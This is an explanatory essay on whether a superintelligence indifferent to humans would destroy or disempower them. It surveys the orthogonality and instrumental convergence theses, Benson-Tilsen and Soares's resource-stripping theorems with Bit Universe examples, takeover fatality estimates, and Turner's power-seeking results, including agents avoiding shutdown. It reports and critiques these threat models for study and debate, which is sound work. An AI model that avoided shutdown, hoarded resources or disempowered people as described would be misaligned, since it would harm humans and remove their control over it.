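# Would a superintelligence preserve other intelligent agents it does not value?

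## What is the question, and where did the argument come from?

A superintelligence is a system much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning. If such a system came to hold effectively all power and did not value humans or other intelligent agents, proponents of a long-standing argument expect that it would destroy or displace them unless their survival was among its goals. They expect this even if the system does not hate the other agents, because those agents occupy matter, energy and space that it could use, and might one day interfere with it or build a rival.

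A few computer scientists and philosophers gave the argument its present form between 2008 and 2012. It concerns what an agent would do once it had power. This is separate from whether anyone will build such an agent and whether it could win a conflict with its makers.

### Optimisers, goals and the orthogonality thesis

An optimiser is an agent that picks the actions it expects to score highest by its own goals. In the essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, described this as steering the world towards outcomes the agent ranks high. An observer who knows the agent's ranking can therefore predict that the world will move towards those outcomes. The agent's power can be measured by the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. A smaller fraction means a more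 powerful optimiser.

A utility function turns the ranking into numbers. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot that likes both chess and checkers and so needs a way to weigh one against the other. With a utility function U, the agent can calculate the expected utility of each action *a* by multiplying the probability of each outcome *o* by its utility and adding up the results (the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)). It then takes the action with the highest total.

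Omohundro expects an advanced system to work this way because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to find and fix such inconsistencies. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) was more guarded about the similar problem of incoherent beliefs. He argued that an agent that expects to meet nobody clever enough to exploit them loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of correcting them.

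A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. For a chess robot, winning games is final. Staying switched on is instrumental, because a robot that is off wins nothing. ("Wants" is shorthand here for how the agent ranks outcomes, and implies nothing about feelings.)

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom formulates it, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He imagines machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate decimals of pi indefinitely, or make as many paperclips as possible. Such machines could be intelligent, because by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any end.

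Yudkowsky and Bostrom give different answers to the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them. Yudkowsky rejects its premise, moral internalism, which is roughly the view that whoever grasps a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it. He made that rejection part of the thesis in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered on Econlib (2016). (Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest too full of jargon to judge.) Bostrom's argument does not require internalism to be false. Even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly.

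Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis seems sound, but the thesis shows only that a superintelligence could be indifferent to humans and gives no probability that a real one would be. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales lists several ways real systems might not be indifferent. Developers might control goals well enough to ensure a minimal respect for humans, training might instil firm limits on the means a system will use, or a very capable system might come to care about human flourishing by reflecting on its reasons. Bales sets these possibilities aside without claiming to refute them. The argument therefore assumes, without showing, that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans.

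### Four attitudes towards others

A little notation helps to separate the attitudes an agent might have. Let V measure how well everything else the agent values turns out, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let S equal 1 if the existing others go on living and 0 if they do not. The agent's utility is then U = V + *w*S, and the weight *w* fixes its attitude:

- Hostility: *w* is below zero, and the agent will give up some of what it otherwise values to see the others dead.
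- Indifference: *w* is exactly zero. The agent's final goals do not depend at all on what happens to the others.
- Small care: *w* is positive but tiny, such as a billionth of everything the agent values.
- Strong care: *w* is large, so that the survival of the others is among the agent's main concerns.

Nobody has an exact boundary between a small motivation and a strong one. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts any motivation above one part in a thousand as large.

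Let *c* be the net gain in V from removing the others. It counts the resources freed and the risks ended, minus any losses from the removal itself and from going without the others' services. The agent removes them when *c* is greater than *w*. An agent that cares strongly about the others would almost never do so, and a hostile one might do so even when *c* is negative. The dispute is about agents that are indifferent or care only a little. Redwood Research regards an active wish to kill humans as unlikely, though not negligible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view of where the danger lies in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a system that cares about perhaps ten million strange things, and happy, free, living humans are not the best way to achieve any of them.

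An indifferent agent may still keep others alive for a time because it finds them useful and *c* is negative. This is different from having a preservation goal, which is a final goal that existing agents go on living. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, for example, might cooperate with humans for as long as cooperation yields more digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying the human species, its conduct changes at once, even though its goal is still the same.

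### The argument in steps

The argument has five steps, and each one raises questions that need separate treatment.

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent's final goals do not mention the others. | Would a very small amount of care be enough? |
| 2. More resources serve almost any goal. | Do most goals really lead an agent to take power over others? Would an agent with limited goals stop before taking everything? |
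| 3. The others occupy resources and might interfere. | Would an indifferent optimiser leave an inhabited region alone? Would weaker agents be removed because they might become a threat? |
| 4. The agent can remove them cheaply. | What would it cost to spare an inhabited planet? Would trade or law protect agents who are much weaker? |
| 5. So it removes them, unless their survival is one of its goals. | Could curiosity, simulation or distant civilisations give it a reason to spare them? |

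In the notation above, the first premise sets *w* to zero and the next three make *c* positive, so the conclusion follows by arithmetic. When *w* is exactly zero, any gain is enough, even a few extra paperclips. In his version on Econlib, Yudkowsky argues that leaving a person alive means forgoing some paperclips. The argument is therefore sensitive to small changes in its first premise. If *w* is even a billionth, the outcome depends on the size of *c*.

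The premise that other agents would be easy to remove depends most on assuming that the superintelligence already holds power. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the reasoning is weaker for an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Its lower chance of success gives it less reason to fight, because it would weigh the utility it expects from aggression against the utility it expects from cooperation. An observer could therefore infer little from its good behaviour about how it would act once it no longer risked defeat.

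### Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, argues that giving an AI system harmless goals is not enough to make it harmless. Omohundro claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would tend to improve themselves, clarify their goals, guard those goals against alteration, protect themselves from harm, gather resources and use them efficiently.

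Omohundro's running example, in his March 2008 talk on the paper, was a chess robot. Nobody has told it to resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself, or steal, yet each of these would help it play more chess. He compared the result to a human sociopath with an obsession. Space, time, free energy and matter help with nearly every goal, he said, and the robot has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. That remark already contains most of the later argument. He concluded that designers must build in human values from the start. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he reduced the case for self-protection to a single conditional about a chess player that someone might turn off. He added that his nine-year-old nephew followed it easily, while some adults at his lectures had stood up red in the face to object.

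The best-known statement of the argument also dates from 2008. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but that you "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The surrounding passage makes a narrower claim than this line suggests, because Yudkowsky assumes an AI with molecular nanotechnology that can rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its target. Such a rearrangement would kill people unless the AI took into account what happens to them when choosing it.

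Bostrom's 2012 paper supplied the general principle, which he named the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals, he proposed, would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, and nobody credits them with a drive to do it. Bostrom discussed five convergent goals, most of them with exceptions:

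- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists later can work for its goal later. Software that copies itself easily may care little about any particular copy.
- Goal preservation. An agent will do more for its present goals in the future if it still has them. It might change them all the same, for instance to make itself a trustworthy partner in a deal.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, though an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of its own.
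- Better technology, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values, once it has counted the cost of developing them.
- Resources. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, and self-copying space probes would make distant supplies very cheap.

The pursuit of resources matters most to the fate of other agents. Bostrom argued that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos. It could use the extra resources to compute better arrangements for the planet and to build stronger defences around it. He acknowledged that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the argument in ways that nobody fully understands.

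His conclusion about humans is likewise conditional. An agent with a goal like pi would "in many situations" have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. A footnote adds that humans might be threats and certainly are physical resources. Two years later, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) made a less qualified claim in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, written for a general audience. They wrote that a superintelligence with almost any final goal would want to take the resources that humans depend on. They also linked the two motives, arguing that the AI would know humans would object to losing those resources, and that this objection would make humans a threat.

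The popular version of the argument leaves out part of the careful one. Even if resources are useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that an agent would take them from someone else, and critics of instrumental convergence have focused on that gap. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who support the argument, also saw a weakness. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, they called the existing arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and built a mathematical model of resource use to put them on firmer ground.

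### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

"Destroy or displace" covers very different outcomes for people. Extinction means that no humans remain. Mass death means that a large share of humans die but the species continues. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over the future, whether or not they survive. Disempowered humans could be eight billion people living comfortably, or a few survivors in a shelter on a planet whose oceans have boiled away.

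Bales further divides disempowerment into three kinds. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation deprives people of the ability to build a decent life by cutting them off from food, shelter or one another. Disenfranchisement takes away humanity's influence over the course of civilisation, but can leave daily life much as it was. Extinction would also end that influence, and losing the influence would remove one protection against extinction, since many of the people who now make decisions care whether humanity continues.

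Redwood Research has estimated how many people would die in an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Humans are disempowered in every such case, but the estimated chance of extinction is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, around 35% of people die on average, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about 50%. Redwood admits that these figures are guesses, and they depend on how it defines extinction and death. Extinction counts only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Rewiring someone's personality without consent counts as death, but scanning a willing person's brain into a computer does not.

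Many disputes about "doom" confuse extinction with disempowerment. Vladimir Nesov observes in *Levels of Doom* that people use the word for both, and that an objection to one may not apply to the other. Showing that a superintelligence would probably care enough to keep humans alive gives us reason to doubt extinction, but no reason to think that humans would keep any say in what happens next, since an agent could satisfy a tiny preservation goal and still take everything else.

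## Would an indifferent optimiser leave an inhabited region alone?

An agent that cares nothing about humans has no wish to harm them, so one might expect it to ignore them. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, expects roughly this. He argues that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the entire universe to expand into and so no reason for violence. He predicts that they will leave Earth and "never look back".

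Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their 2016 model partly to ask when an agent would leave alone a region it did not care about. In the model, the agent takes resources from the region whenever it gains more than it uses up in getting them and the gain helps it do better elsewhere. The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect them to seem trivial to anyone who already accepts Omohundro's reasoning. It is harder to say how far the result applies to a real inhabited planet.

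### Regions, actions and resources

The model's universe has a finite number of regions, and time moves in steps. Each region *i* is in some state sᵢ. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Its options in a region depend on the resources it commits there. The action changes the region's state and determines which resources the agent gets back. Doing nothing is always possible and needs no resources.

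"Resources" covers more than matter and energy. A technique for turning ore into metal counts as a resource, because some actions require it. Space travel can be treated the same way, since the agent cannot affect a distant region until it has acquired and used whatever the journey requires.

The agent gives each region's final state a score and adds up the scores:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

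The agent then chooses whichever feasible strategy ends with the highest total. It is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value for every possible state of that region, so that a thriving city and a cloud of dust score the same. Such an agent acts in the region only to get resources it can use elsewhere.

### Cheap lunches and the three theorems

Suppose the agent commits a set of resources R to a region, and a set Y comes back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the following terms:

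- A null action yields nothing new, so everything in Y was already in R (Y ⊆ R).
- An action preserves resources if Y includes everything in R (Y ⊇ R).
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null. The agent may have to lend something to the region, but it gets the loan back with a gain.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no loan.

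They give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Their definition requires every step to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if a single step is long enough to include both building them and recovering that energy.

A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the rest of the universe if it borrows only what that plan leaves idle. Now let H be an inhabited region, and define three numbers:

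- *u* is the highest total the agent can reach outside H without any resources from H.
- *b* is the total it reaches outside H with some plan that runs on the proceeds of a compatible cheap lunch in H.
- *d* is the largest difference that the state of H can make to the agent's utility. An indifferent agent has *d* = 0.

The theorems are then:

- **Theorem 1.** If *d* = 0 and some optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch in H, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in H.
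- **Theorem 2.** If *d* = 0 and *b* > *u*, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in H.
- **Theorem 3.** If *b* > *u* + *d*, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in H, even though the agent cares about H to some extent.

Theorem 1 shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking from H. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more options cannot lower the best result an agent can reach, but need not raise it. They add that acquiring resources in the real world has drawbacks and provokes responses. Theorem 2 therefore also requires that the resources from H make a better result possible.

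The proof of Theorem 2 compares two strategies. The first is any strategy that draws nothing new from H. Its actions in the other regions must run without help from H, so it scores at most *u* there. The second takes the cheap lunch and uses the resources it yields to carry out the plan worth *b*. Because the agent is indifferent to H, H adds the same constant *k* to both totals. Since *b* + *k* is greater than *u* + *k*, the strategy that leaves H alone is not optimal.

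Theorem 3 covers the worst case, in which taking the resources turns H from the state the agent likes best into the state it likes least. The agent then loses *d*, but the plan is still worthwhile if it gains more than *d* elsewhere. This is the earlier rule for removing others, with *b* − *u* as the net gain *c* and *d* replacing the weight on their survival.

The converse of the theorem does not hold. An agent may enter H even when *d* is larger than the gain, because *d* measures the largest possible loss and the actual loss may be much smaller. For example, an agent that cares a great deal about H might still take something whose absence barely changes the region.

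### A small Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for matter too disordered to be of further use. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may value them more in some regions than in others.

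Suppose there are two regions and the agent starts with no energy. Region A has four bits, all at 0, each worth 1 to the agent if set to 1. Region H is inhabited and has four bits, all at 1, each worth *w*. If the agent leaves H alone, it must burn two of the bits in A to get the energy to set the other two to 1, for a total of 2 + 4*w*. If it burns all four bits in H, it can set every bit in A to 1, for a total of 4.

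The agent could also burn only part of H. The table gives the best total for each choice, first in general, then for an agent that cares little about H and for one that cares more.

| Bits burned in H | 1s in region A at the end | Total utility | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 4*w* | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 3*w* | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 2*w* | 3.4 | 4.6 |
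| 3 | 3 | 3 + *w* | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The agent strips H completely when *w* is below 0.5 and leaves it intact when *w* is above 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 because burning two bits in H saves the agent from burning one bit in A. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. With *u* = 2, *b* = 4 and *d* = 4*w*, the condition *b* > *u* + *d* becomes 4 > 2 + 4*w*, or *w* < 0.5.

For an indifferent agent, with *w* = 0, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result. If the other regions together contain at least as many 0s as H has bits, every optimal strategy leaves at most one bit of H unburned. To see why, suppose two bits in H survive. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the survivors for the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned some bit elsewhere for fuel. It could have burned one of the survivors instead and, if necessary,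 burned the other to set the spared bit to 1. Either change improves the outcome, so the original strategy was not optimal.

The condition about 0s matters because if all four bits in region A were already 1s, the agent would have nothing to spend energy on. Burning H and leaving it alone would score the same, and only Theorem 1 would apply.

### An agent that values the region

In the Bit Universe, a high value of *w* protects only the 1s in H, which may not be enough to keep its inhabitants safe. Suppose that H contains the pattern 1100 and that its inhabitants want to keep all of it, including the 0s. Region A still has four 0s. If *w* is 0.9, the agent keeps the two 1s in H but burns the two 0s for fuel, so H ends up as 11XX. If *w* is 2, the agent values H more than its own projects elsewhere, so it uses energy from A to turn H's 0s into 1s, and H ends up as 1111. The inhabitants lose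 their pattern in both cases.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that no optimal strategy leaves more than one 0 in a region the agent values. They conclude that the agent does not leave the inhabited region, H, alone, whatever its values are. They argue that because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, an agent that pushes the world to an extreme by its own standards is unlikely to satisfy human preferences.

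That conclusion holds for the agents in this example, which value only 1s. The general model allows other goals. If an agent also gets a bonus of K when H still reads 1100 at the end, leaving H alone gives 2 + K and burning it gives 4, so the agent keeps the pattern whenever K is greater than 2. This bonus is a simple preservation goal. The example therefore shows that valuing something about an inhabited region is different from valuing what its inhabitants want, and that only valuing what they want reliably protects them. It does not show that an agent could not have such values.

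### From taking something to taking everything

The theorems prove less than the word "strip" implies. A non-null action is any action that yields a new resource, such as putting a solar panel in an empty desert or collecting a small tax. Theorem 2 guarantees at least one such action in H, and that action could be harmless to everyone who lives there.

For the same reasoning to lead from one action to a dead planet, each further unit of resources must be worth more than the resources used to get it, until the agent has taken something people need to stay alive. This condition always holds in the Bit Universe because every bit is equally easy to burn. If two of H's four bits instead lay deep underground, and reaching each one took as much energy as burning it yields, an indifferent agent would burn the two accessible bits and gain nothing by going after the others. Whether the inhabitants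 survived would depend on which bits they needed.

Living people can also supply resources. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an acquisitive superintelligence that is too strong for humans to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce. In the model, it limits what it takes, and humanity avoids catastrophe. Humans fare worst when a powerful superintelligence has no long-term stake in their future.

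Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an indifferent agent might trade or cooperate with the inhabitants, as the AI writers J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had predicted, but only while this gained it more than force or other means would. If the agent could gain far more by rearranging the region, for example by covering it with robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, it would do so with little regard for whether the region remained fit to live in. This is a stronger claim than "every optimal strategy includes a non-null action". It depends on the judgement that people would not survive the use of their planet that most benefits an agent with advanced technology. That seems likely if the agent can rebuild a planet's surface at will, but it is a claim about engineering and does not follow from the theorems.

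### Richer resources elsewhere

Tipler's argument depends on comparing Earth with everywhere else, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say is the wrong comparison. They grant that computers may be easier to cool in space and that the asteroid belt may be a better place for solar panels. But an agent that goes to the asteroid belt can still come back for Earth. Showing that it would leave Earth alone requires showing that stripping Earth as well would use more resources than it yielded.

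Suppose the Bit Universe also contains an uninhabited region B, with 1,000 bits whose final state does not matter to the agent, and region A is enlarged to 2,000 bits, all at 0. Without H, the agent can burn all of B and then a quarter of A, and it finishes with 1,500 1s. If it also burns the four bits in H, it finishes with 1,502. H added the same two 1s when it was the only outside source of fuel, so a source 250 times its size has not reduced its value to the agent.

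Tipler would be right in one case. If region A had only its original four 0s, region B would supply more energy than the agent could ever use, and the bits in H would be worthless to it. Abundance protects H when it exceeds what the agent can use, so the size of the universe matters only relative to the agent's ambitions. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that civilisation would eventually outgrow even the full output of the Sun under any sustained rate of growth in energy demand. And an agent whose needs were fully met would still have no reason to spare H. It would be indifferent between burning H and leaving it, so any slight further consideration could decide the matter.

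Tipler compares the AIs' departure to the human migration out of the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. The comparison does not help him much, because millions of people live in the Rift Valley today and Kenya gets a large part of its electricity from geothermal wells there. A resource's distance matters as well as its richness. The asteroid belt holds far more metal than Australia, but mining companies dig in Australia because it is easier to reach. An AI built on Earth would start with its machines here.

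A better version of the abundance argument is that the agent might never get round to Earth if all its machines could always do something more profitable elsewhere. In the model, a "cheap lunch" has to run on resources that the agent's other plans leave idle. This might delay the agent for a while, especially if Earth were hard to mine. It is less convincing over long periods, because an agent that can build more machines from the proceeds does not have to take them from other work. Potapov (2026) argues more narrowly, in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, that the chance to build industry in space would weaken an AI's motives for conflict, and he accepts that this would not solve the problem of aligning its goals with ours.

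Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, replies to Tipler's argument that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and that harvesting the biosphere is worthwhile if it contains more energy than it takes to extract. Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds an analogy in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth …*. Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, could easily afford to give you $77, but that gives him no reason to do it.

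The analogy is sound as a reply to Tipler, who relies on abundance alone, but abundance could still matter in combination with something else. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the AI would gain so little by killing humans that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh it. Soares answered that his post was about an AI with no such preference. Both positions are consistent with the theorem. In its terms, Christiano thinks that *b* − *u* is very small for Earth and that *d* is probably not zero, so perfect indifference is a poor guide to what would happen.

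In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares still think the most likely outcome of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes Earth for resources. The model supports that forecast only if we also assume that the AI would be close to indifferent and that it would gain more from taking Earth apart than it would use in doing so.

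### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their models are simple, and claim to have confirmed Omohundro's intuitions only as far as such models apply to reality. The simplifications do not all favour the same side of the argument.

The Bit Universe model assumes that regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. The paper calls this "not entirely realistic", because physics has no such boundaries. The real world looks more dangerous for the inhabitants than the model does, because an agent in the Bit Universe has to enter the inhabited region H to harm it, whereas a real one could ruin Earth without touching it. Soares points out that an AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would leave Earth to freeze. Christiano finds it more plausible that waste from very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate. An indifferent agent would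 have no reason to prevent either.

The model also assumes that the agent can find the best feasible strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say makes the agent more or less omniscient. Real systems must approximate. They concede that their result may be little help in predicting which strategies a particular limited algorithm would find, but they remain confident that a sufficiently powerful system of roughly this kind would strip a region if it could work out how. This limitation matters less for a superintelligence than for a weaker system, although even a superintelligence would face uncertainty that the model leaves out. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds formal support for the idea that agents with many different goals would acquire resources, but only under considerable idealisation.

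Other agents hardly appear in the model. The inhabitants of H are part of the region's state, and the agent can predict exactly how they will respond to anything it does. They cannot surprise it, bargain with it or call on an ally. The paper says its framework can handle other agents only if the first agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions, and it leaves competition between equally powerful agents to later work. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in the model can damage it unless someone adds a special rule. This makes the model a poor tool for studying self-preservation or the removal of threats.

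Adding up separate scores for each region rules out goals that make one region's value depend on what other regions contain, and some of those goals would matter here. An agent might want at least one living civilisation to exist somewhere, and would then value H more if H contained the only one. Or it might want a fixed total of something across the universe and have no use for more.

Finally, the agent's utility in this model depends only on the last state. An agent that valued H could quarry it for most of history and restore it just before the end. It would then have no reason to keep the original inhabitants alive, unless its goals distinguished them from replacements. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) restates the model with utility summed over every time step, which would give the agent more reason to keep a region it valued intact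 throughout.

Thorstad mainly objects that the theorems add little to what we already knew. An agent that cares nothing for humanity will not treat it well, just as he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He finds Theorem 3 no more alarming, because nearly every decision-maker sometimes moves resources from one place to another, and often should. The theorem would support a forecast of catastrophe only if someone showed that a superintelligence is likely to find trade-offs worthwhile on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity.

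This is a fair account of the mathematics' limits. A reader commenting on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an informal guide to the paper, similarly argued that instrumental convergence is a claim about the world, so nobody can prove it as a theorem. One can only build toy models in which it occurs, then ask how much the result depends on their details and how closely they resemble reality. The reader still expected it to occur in a wide range of models and to matter in practice. But Thorstad's coffee bean example also concedes the result that it treats as obvious, and that is the result needed to answer Tipler and others, who claimed that an indifferent superintelligence would leave humanity alone.

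Thorstad also asks why anyone should expect H to have a low weight. He argues that human designers would choose the weights and could make *w* large, in which case resources would flow into the human region. Designers could also have the agent estimate the probability that humans would consider an action morally acceptable, or at least not catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by that probability. In the first Bit Universe example, an indifferent agent that put this probability at 0.1 for burning H would score the plan at 0.4 instead of 4, so it would leave H alone and get a utility of 2.

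Either change would give the agent a reason to spare H, so neither contradicts the theorems. The dispute is about how easily designers could make such a change. Thorstad's first proposal has the same problem as the pattern 1100 example, in which the agent overwrote the pattern when *w* was 2 because it valued the region for something its inhabitants did not want. His second avoids this by referring directly to human judgement, but it requires an agent that estimates that judgement honestly and keeps applying the rule when the stakes are high. The designer of a toy model can write the rule down, but developers of present AI systems shape behaviour through training and have no line of code in which to set *w*.

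## Do most goals really lead an agent to take power over others?

The extinction argument relies on instrumental convergence as a claim about agents in general, not only those in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people make under this one name:

- **Goal realisation.** Certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
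- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom calls instrumental values convergent when attaining them would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals (goal realisation). He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values (goal pursuit). The extinction argument requires the stronger claim that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity (catastrophic goal pursuit). It also requires a further step from disempowerment to extinction, because an agent could disempower humanity and still leave everyone alive.

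Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway.

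Neither obstacle would much restrain an indifferent superintelligence that already held effectively all power. It would have faced most of the drawbacks and risks of getting power by then. (Gallow warns that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so we cannot call the drawbacks small for an AI without assuming something about its desires.) It would also lack Thorstad's scruples. The bank example gives us a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be indifferent, but little evidence about what an indifferent one would do.

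Thorstad accepts that developers will probably build AI systems with somewhat undesirable goals, but these could be as minor as slightly overvaluing people drinking green tea. An agent would be catastrophic only if it gave far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or valued something else so highly that the gains it could achieve outweighed that concern. In the notation used earlier, *c*, the gain from removing people, is greater than *w*, the weight on their survival, in both cases. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that most agents would be like this, and he examines the best-known attempt to prove something close to it.

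### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, aim to show that a tendency towards power follows from the structure of an agent's environment and is not something people read into machines. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Its next state depends only on its present state, its action and sometimes chance. A reward function R gives each state a numerical reward, which the agent collects whenever it visits that state. A reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. The optimal value V*(*s*, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect starting from state *s*.

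Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging the optimal value over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The fraction at the front converts the discounted total into an average reward per step, which stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

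Their main example gives an agent an irreversible choice between three options: enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room has an upper and a lower position. In the right room, the agent can stay in either position for as long as it likes. In the left room, it can stay in the lower position, but it must leave the upper one as soon as it arrives. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave.

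Suppose every state has a reward drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down gets whatever reward that state happens to have, which is 1/2 on average. In the right room it can pick the better of two positions, and the better of two such draws averages 2/3. The left room falls in between. For a very patient agent, the figures are:

| Choice | POWER | Share of reward functions for which it is the best choice |
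|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1/2 | 24% |
| Left room | 7/12 | 29% |
| Right room | 2/3 | 47% |

The theorem doesn't depend on this particular distribution. Rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way gives a set of reward functions. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour going right over left if, in every such set, at least as many strictly favour right as strictly favour left. They prove this by swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts on the right. The right room offers everything the left room does and one more option, so if left was strictly better before the swap, right is strictly better after it. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right.

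Thorstad gives an example of such a reshuffle. An agent that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the two positions on the left and 1 to each of the two on the right will shut itself down. If the 3 is swapped with one of the 1s, the agent will go right instead.

The tendency becomes stronger when there are more final states to choose from. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates this with noughts and crosses under random rewards. At one point in the game, a move that keeps five final positions within reach is best for 50% of goals, while each move that ends the game immediately is best for 10%. Most reward functions likewise lead a patient agent to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is only one of many final states.

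"Most" can mean barely more than half, and even in the three-way example shutdown is the best choice for about a quarter of reward functions. The best policy also doesn't always lead to the state with more POWER. In a counterexample from the paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is still the best one for two-thirds of random reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour on the way to what most of those agents want.

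None of these results involve other agents. Turner and colleagues extrapolate that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they have not proved this. They add that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER would disempower others.

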